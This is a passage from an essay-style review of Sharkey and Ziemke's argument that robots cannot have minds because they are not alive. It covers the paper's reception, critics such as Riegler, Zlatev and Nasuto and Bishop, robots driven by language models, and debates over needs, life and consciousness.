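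Only weak embodiment remains possible for existing robots. Researchers study an allopoietic machine, as the paper Baxter quotes puts it, "as if" it were autopoietic, and use it to learn about animals. The builders of the robot cricket, for example, gave it two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears. Ziemke explains that in both the cricket and the robot this spacing reduces the internal processing needed to respond to the right sound frequencies. The body does part of a job that one might otherwise have attributed to the brain. The robot could test this idea about hearing even though it had wheels and resembled a cricket in hardly any other way, and whether it had any interest in the song was irrelevant. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, accordingly treats such work as a new method of biological modelling rather than a separate field.

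In 2002, Ziemke suggested that a "more natural route" to an actual mind would be to try to create artificial autopoietic systems. He didn't expect these to be remotely like human beings. Their advantage is that nobody would have to build a body first and then try to make a software mind develop inside it. He referred to the philosopher Margaret Boden, whose work on metabolism gives some idea of what this route would require.

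Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses in which a thing might metabolise. In the weakest, it depends on energy to exist. Even a virtual creature does that, since it vanishes when the computer loses power. In a stronger sense, each individual has its own supply of energy and uses it up as it acts. Boden (1998), a longer version of the article, gives Walter's self-recharging tortoises as an early example. Robots like them could count as alive by this standard. In the strongest sense, which Boden takes to be the biologist's, a living thing also uses energy to build and maintain its own body. It has to make new molecules, store energy for later and balance building material up with breaking it down. Taking electricity from a plug or a battery is far from enough to meet this standard.

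Boden notes that this last sense resembles autopoiesis but isn't identical to it. It excludes every robot that isn't biochemical but allows for artificial life with its own biochemistry. If an artificial autopoietic system has to meet a similar standard, Ziemke's approach would require chemistry rather than robotics, and the result would be closer to a manufactured microbe than to a robot. Boden's argument is also about what counts as living, so someone could agree that no robot of metal and silicon will ever be alive and still ask why a thing has to be alive to have a mind. Ziemke and Sharkey answer that only living things have needs, but the cricket's song already casts doubt on that claim.

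## How was the paper received, and does its argument apply to later robots?

The paper had a modest readership. By December 2026, Crossref, the registry through which publishers share reference lists, had counted 44 citations of it, and OpenAlex, a broader open index, had counted 59, four of them from 2025. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) both list the paper in their references. The latter looks for ways to design AI based on interoception, an animal's sense of the inside of its own body. Critics have mostly responded to other works by Sharkey and Ziemke, chiefly the 2000 chapter and Ziemke's 2002 article, which make much the same case.

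### What the authors did with the argument

Ziemke soon placed the idea of a living body in a list of meanings that people give to embodiment. *Are Robots Embodied?* lists five, and *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) lists six. The broadest is structural coupling, which requires only that a system and its environment can disturb each other's state. A granite outcrop in the Antarctic is embodied in this sense, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind. Historical embodiment also requires that such interaction has shaped the system over time. Physical embodiment requires a material body, which a chair also has. Organismoid embodiment requires a body that resembles an organism's in form or senses. The robot cricket qualifies, but only because of the distance between its microphones.

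Organismic embodiment, which Ziemke derives from his work with Sharkey, requires a living body. It was the last and most restrictive notion on the 2001 list. The sixth notion, social embodiment, concerns the role of postures and facial expressions in interactions between people, and does not specify what kind of body is required.

Ziemke admits that organismic embodiment covers every living thing, so it "dodges the question" of what makes human or higher-animal cognition particularly interesting. Ziemke's later *Embodied AI as Science* restates the idea more cautiously, as the view that a self-maintaining body is crucial to "at least some aspects of mind", such as selfhood and experience. This is much weaker than saying that all cognition needs a living body. On this view, a robot might plan or use language and lack only the experience.

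In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) turn the criticism into advice for engineers. They ask how to design a system so that features of the world matter from its own perspective and not just the designer's. They argue that a body that senses and acts is necessary for this but not sufficient. They add two requirements, constitutive autonomy and adaptivity, and derive a design principle from each. Roughly, a system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains itself as a distinct individual, and adaptivity if it adjusts its behaviour to stay within the limits it can survive. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it starves has both, while a cell that merely holds together until its food runs out has only constitutive autonomy.

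The second requirement improves on the earlier argument, which tried to show from self-maintenance alone that a response can go well or badly. It also reflects a higher standard than in 1991, when *The Embodied Mind* described Brooks's robots as a "fully enactive approach to AI". Froese and Ziemke think many researchers would now disagree with that description, partly because the robots lack constitutive autonomy. Their main aim is still to build better models of natural cognition, but a machine that really met both requirements would be hard to describe as only a model.

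Sharkey's public statements stayed close to the 2001 conclusion. In a 2009 interview with *New Scientist*, he described AI as impressive engineering that helps to model living systems but does not replace them, and said there was no evidence of progress towards a sentient machine. In 2022, Ziemke published a review with Sam Thellman and Maartje de Graaf of research on how people attribute mental states to robots. This research makes the AutoHans error a subject for experiments.

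### How much biology does a mind need?

The fullest response to Sharkey and Ziemke is Hooijmans and Keijzer's *Robotics, biological grounding and the Fregean tradition* (2007), which cites the 2001 paper but draws mainly on the 2000 chapter. They point out that a six-legged robot looks like an insect, but the likeness may be superficial. They ask which features of an animal a robot needs to count as an agent, and call this the biological grounding problem. An engineer can add sensors and motors, then learning, then an evolved control system. At every stage short of a full organism, a critic can say that something is still missing, and nobody has a criterion for when to stop.

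Hooijmans and Keijzer propose studying cognition first in simple organisms, such as bacteria and the worm *C. elegans*. Whether anything non-living could have cognition then becomes a side issue. This is a sensible research strategy, but it can't support the claim that robots have no minds, because it sets that question aside. They also report the opposing view of the philosopher Andy Clark, who regards the body as a stable platform for processing information and calls tying cognition to biology "biochauvinism".

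Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, responds to the 2000 chapter and agrees with its conclusion about existing robots, but for a different reason. By his definition, a system is embodied if it has become competent in the surroundings where it developed. It doesn't have to be alive or even have a physical body, so a computer program could qualify. Present machines don't qualify because somebody designed them. A watchmaker can specify each part of a watch and its effect on the others, because the parts interact in a few simple ways. In an organism, too many parts affect one another for any designer to work out the effects beforehand, so the only way to get such a system is to let it develop.

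By Riegler's definition, a system is embodied if it has gained competence in the environment where it developed. Riegler points out that the horse Clever Hans was embodied in the physical world, where reading the right cues got him a reward, but not in the world of arithmetic. But competence doesn't settle whether anything matters to the system that has it. A program that learns chess by playing millions of games against itself would seem to be embodied in chess by this definition, but that gives us no reason to think losing matters to it.

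### Zlatev's robot child

Jordan Zlatev offered a harder case in 2001. He saw "no good reason to assume that intentionality is an exclusively biological property", and proposed a robot that would grow up among people. As Ziemke reports in the 2002 article, it would have organs of perception and movement, and systems of motivation, memory and learning. It would take part in the practices and language games of a community and develop in stages, with each skill building on earlier ones. Brooks's group, with Cog, and Hideki Kozima, with Infanoid, were already attempting something similar. Both robots were torsos with heads, arms and hands, and were meant to learn from human caregivers.

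In Ziemke's extension of the story, a family buys such a robot, now with legs, and it learns the names of the family, the dog and the things in the house. Without the family's knowledge, it plays with the neighbour's children and picks up new words, and it may even go to school. Eventually nobody can tell its conversation or physical actions from a human's. Winfried Nöth, who works on the theory of signs, had argued that a machine's goals always come from the engineer who designed it and the user who switches it on. That is difficult to maintain here, because neither the engineer nor the family chose the words the robot learned next door, and other speakers can correct its mistakes as they would a child's.

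Ziemke first replies that the Chinese room still applies to the robot's programs, but this reply is open to Harnad's objection. Ziemke then argues that, because robot bodies differ from living ones, the robot probably would not behave like a human being and, even if it did, probably would not have a human-like mind. This second argument does not refute much of Zlatev's claim, because the thought experiment already assumes the behaviour, and a robot without a human-like mind could still have a mind of another kind.

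Ziemke does answer Zlatev when he argues that signs have intrinsic meaning only for self-maintaining systems. But he doesn't explain why the motivation that Zlatev builds into the robot would have to come from metabolism. He usually argues that only a designer or observer can judge a robot's success, and he leaves unclear how this applies to a word that the robot uses correctly by a whole community's standards.

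He could have said that a child learns to speak partly because it needs other people to feed and comfort it, whereas the robot loses nothing if nobody understands it. I find this convincing for a robot that only imitates speech, but less convincing for a robot that relies on people's help in everything it does, unless only biological needs count. Zlatev himself seems to have moved towards biology, since his 2002 article on the subject is titled "Meaning = Life (+ Culture)".

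Schmidt (2006) criticises the same article by Ziemke on different grounds in *Machinery, Intelligence and Our Intentionality*, a paper in *tripleC* that doesn't cite the 2001 paper. Schmidt accuses Ziemke, Zlatev, Brooks and others of "double talk" for claiming only to model cognition when their real goal is to recreate human beings. As evidence, he cites Ziemke's statement that, if cognition depends on the body, building humanoid robots is the only way to "achieve or study" human-like intelligence in artefacts. But Ziemke is only stating what would follow from an assumption, and he goes on to argue that such robots will not develop intrinsic meaning. He does openly allow that artificial minds might be possible through artificial living systems.

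Schmidt makes a better point about selfhood, which he thinks depends on communication with others. A person who loses a leg is still the same person, so giving a computer limbs may be the wrong place to start. This is a stronger objection to humanoid robotics than to phenomenal embodiment, because the amputee still has a living body.

### Robots with living parts

In *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, Nasuto and Bishop argue that building robots partly from living tissue wouldn't be enough to answer the objection that robots aren't alive. They don't cite the 2001 paper, though they credit Froese and Ziemke with similar objections to ordinary robots.

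Nasuto and Bishop begin with the question "Are you hungry?" The man in the Chinese room can follow rules for answering questions about the outside world, but he can't use them to report his own hunger. If the people outside locked him in, he would starve, unable to ask for food in Chinese. Nasuto and Bishop conclude that more sensors would only lengthen the rule book, and that meaning also has to be grounded in a body's internal states. The example is weaker for a robot, because the people outside are asking the robot, not the man inside it, and the rules could cover the robot's battery level. Nasuto and Bishop could still say that a low battery isn't hunger, but that depends on the claim about living bodies, not on the example of the man.

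Nasuto and Bishop next consider an "animat", a robot controlled by living nerve cells. A team at the University of Reading that included Nasuto grew cells from the cortex of rat foetuses on a plate with an 8-by-8 grid of electrodes. Each culture contained tens of thousands of neurons, which formed new connections and began to fire spontaneously. Signals from a small robot's ultrasonic sensors stimulated the culture, and computers turned the culture's activity into motor commands. The robot could avoid obstacles. Nasuto and Bishop deny that such a system understands anything, because the cells have laboratory equipment instead of a body and any training they receive serves the experimenters' purposes.

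Nasuto and Bishop then consider an animal with its whole body intact. In a 2007 experiment by Karl Deisseroth's group, light shone into the right motor cortex of a genetically modified mouse made it keep turning left. When the light went off, the mouse explored normally again. Nasuto and Bishop imagine using this kind of control to make a mouse press levers in a sequence that gives correct answers in Chinese. They argue that the mouse would understand none of it, because the movements wouldn't come from its own needs.

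The mouse case is a problem for any version of Sharkey and Ziemke's view on which being alive is enough to make a system's signals meaningful to it. The mouse is alive, but the lever presses mean nothing to it as Chinese. The case can't show that life is necessary for meaning, though, because the mouse is alive both when it explores and when the light drives it.

### Robots that run on language models

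Some robots now run on large models trained on text and images. One example is Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. The model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces commands for the robot's motors. Sharkey and Ziemke were writing about much simpler machines that sought lamps and avoided walls, so applying their argument to these newer robots extends it beyond anything in the 2001 paper.

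One part of the argument has not held up. In 2002 Ziemke wrote that nobody could build a computer like HAL, from the film *2001*, in the foreseeable future. He also expected the poor integration of body and program to prevent humanoid robots from behaving like people. Language models, which have no body, now converse as fluently as HAL, so fluent conversation evidently doesn't require a body, let alone a living one. *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (Chemero, 2023) may still be right about how these models work.

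The AutoHans error, however, is easier to make now. With the light-seeking robot, all the talk of likes and fears came from the people watching. A robot with a language model can itself tell its owner that it is afraid of the stairs. Because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, it could produce that sentence whether or not it felt anything. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) offers a useful pair of terms here, adapted from Henry Shevlin's work on AI without a body. Anthropomorphism lies in how users respond to a system, while anthropomimesis lies in the human-like features of the system itself. A talking robot adds anthropomimesis to the anthropomorphism that the light-seeking robot already prompted, so its descriptions of its own feelings are poor evidence that it has any.

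The argument from needs holds up better. *Glamour muscles* (Beaulieu and Kriegman, 2023) makes a similar argument about current AI. A phone can warn its owner that its battery is low but, like Walter's tortoise, it isn't harmed if the battery runs out. No one could train a computer by withholding electricity until it did something useful, because nothing in how a computer is organised makes it act to obtain energy. Installing a language model in a robot doesn't change this.

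Beaulieu and Kriegman also deny that movement is special. Whether a machine moves an arm or writes a sentence, its engineers have decided in advance what counts as an input and an output. Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that real embodiment means taking part in the design and upkeep of one's own body, so a program that couldn't move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than "a walking, talking robot".

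They describe one machine without living parts that partly achieved this. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy for further growth only where a circuit's output showed some sensitivity to sound. The circuits came to respond to vibration, although nobody had designed a sensor for it. This makes the distinction between organisms that grow their own parts and machines that people assemble less clear. However, Pask still chose sound as the criterion and controlled the energy supply.

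### Does a mind depend on life?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has become a prominent defender of the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he argues for this view and questions whether computation could be enough. He links experience to the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which help to keep the body alive. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. His view is close to phenomenal embodiment, but he separates consciousness from intelligence, so it allows that a machine could be intelligent.

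Functionalists disagree, because they define a mental state by what it does, so anything with the right organisation could have it, whatever it is made of. In a well-known argument for a related view, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person would behave the same throughout, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience would fade while they went on describing it as before. Someone on Seth's side can answer that neurons also repair themselves and manage their own energy, so the chips would either leave something out or have to do much of what living cells do.

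I think the disagreement is about what a need is. If a need is a condition that a system monitors and acts to maintain, engineers can build one, and Walter's tortoise arguably had one when it went back to its hutch to recharge. If a system needs something only when it would break down without it, the tortoise had no needs. The risk of breaking down is not enough to create a need, though, because whirlpools and soufflés also fall apart, as Beaulieu and Kriegman note, and do nothing to prevent it. Sharkey and Ziemke require the second kind of need, but a functionalist can ask why having a mind should depend on it.

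A robot might also have a mind quite unlike an animal's. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* asks whether sophisticated behaviour should lead us to accept that consciousness could have a radically different basis in other beings. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is more doubtful that our concepts apply to such a mind. According to Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds*, he thinks our intuitions about minds come from our own evolutionary, embodied and social experience, and may lead us to see a coherent self in an AI that has none. A robot body only partly removes this difficulty. The same model can run in many robots at once, and its operators can pause or copy it, so it isn't clear which body would be the centre of its world.
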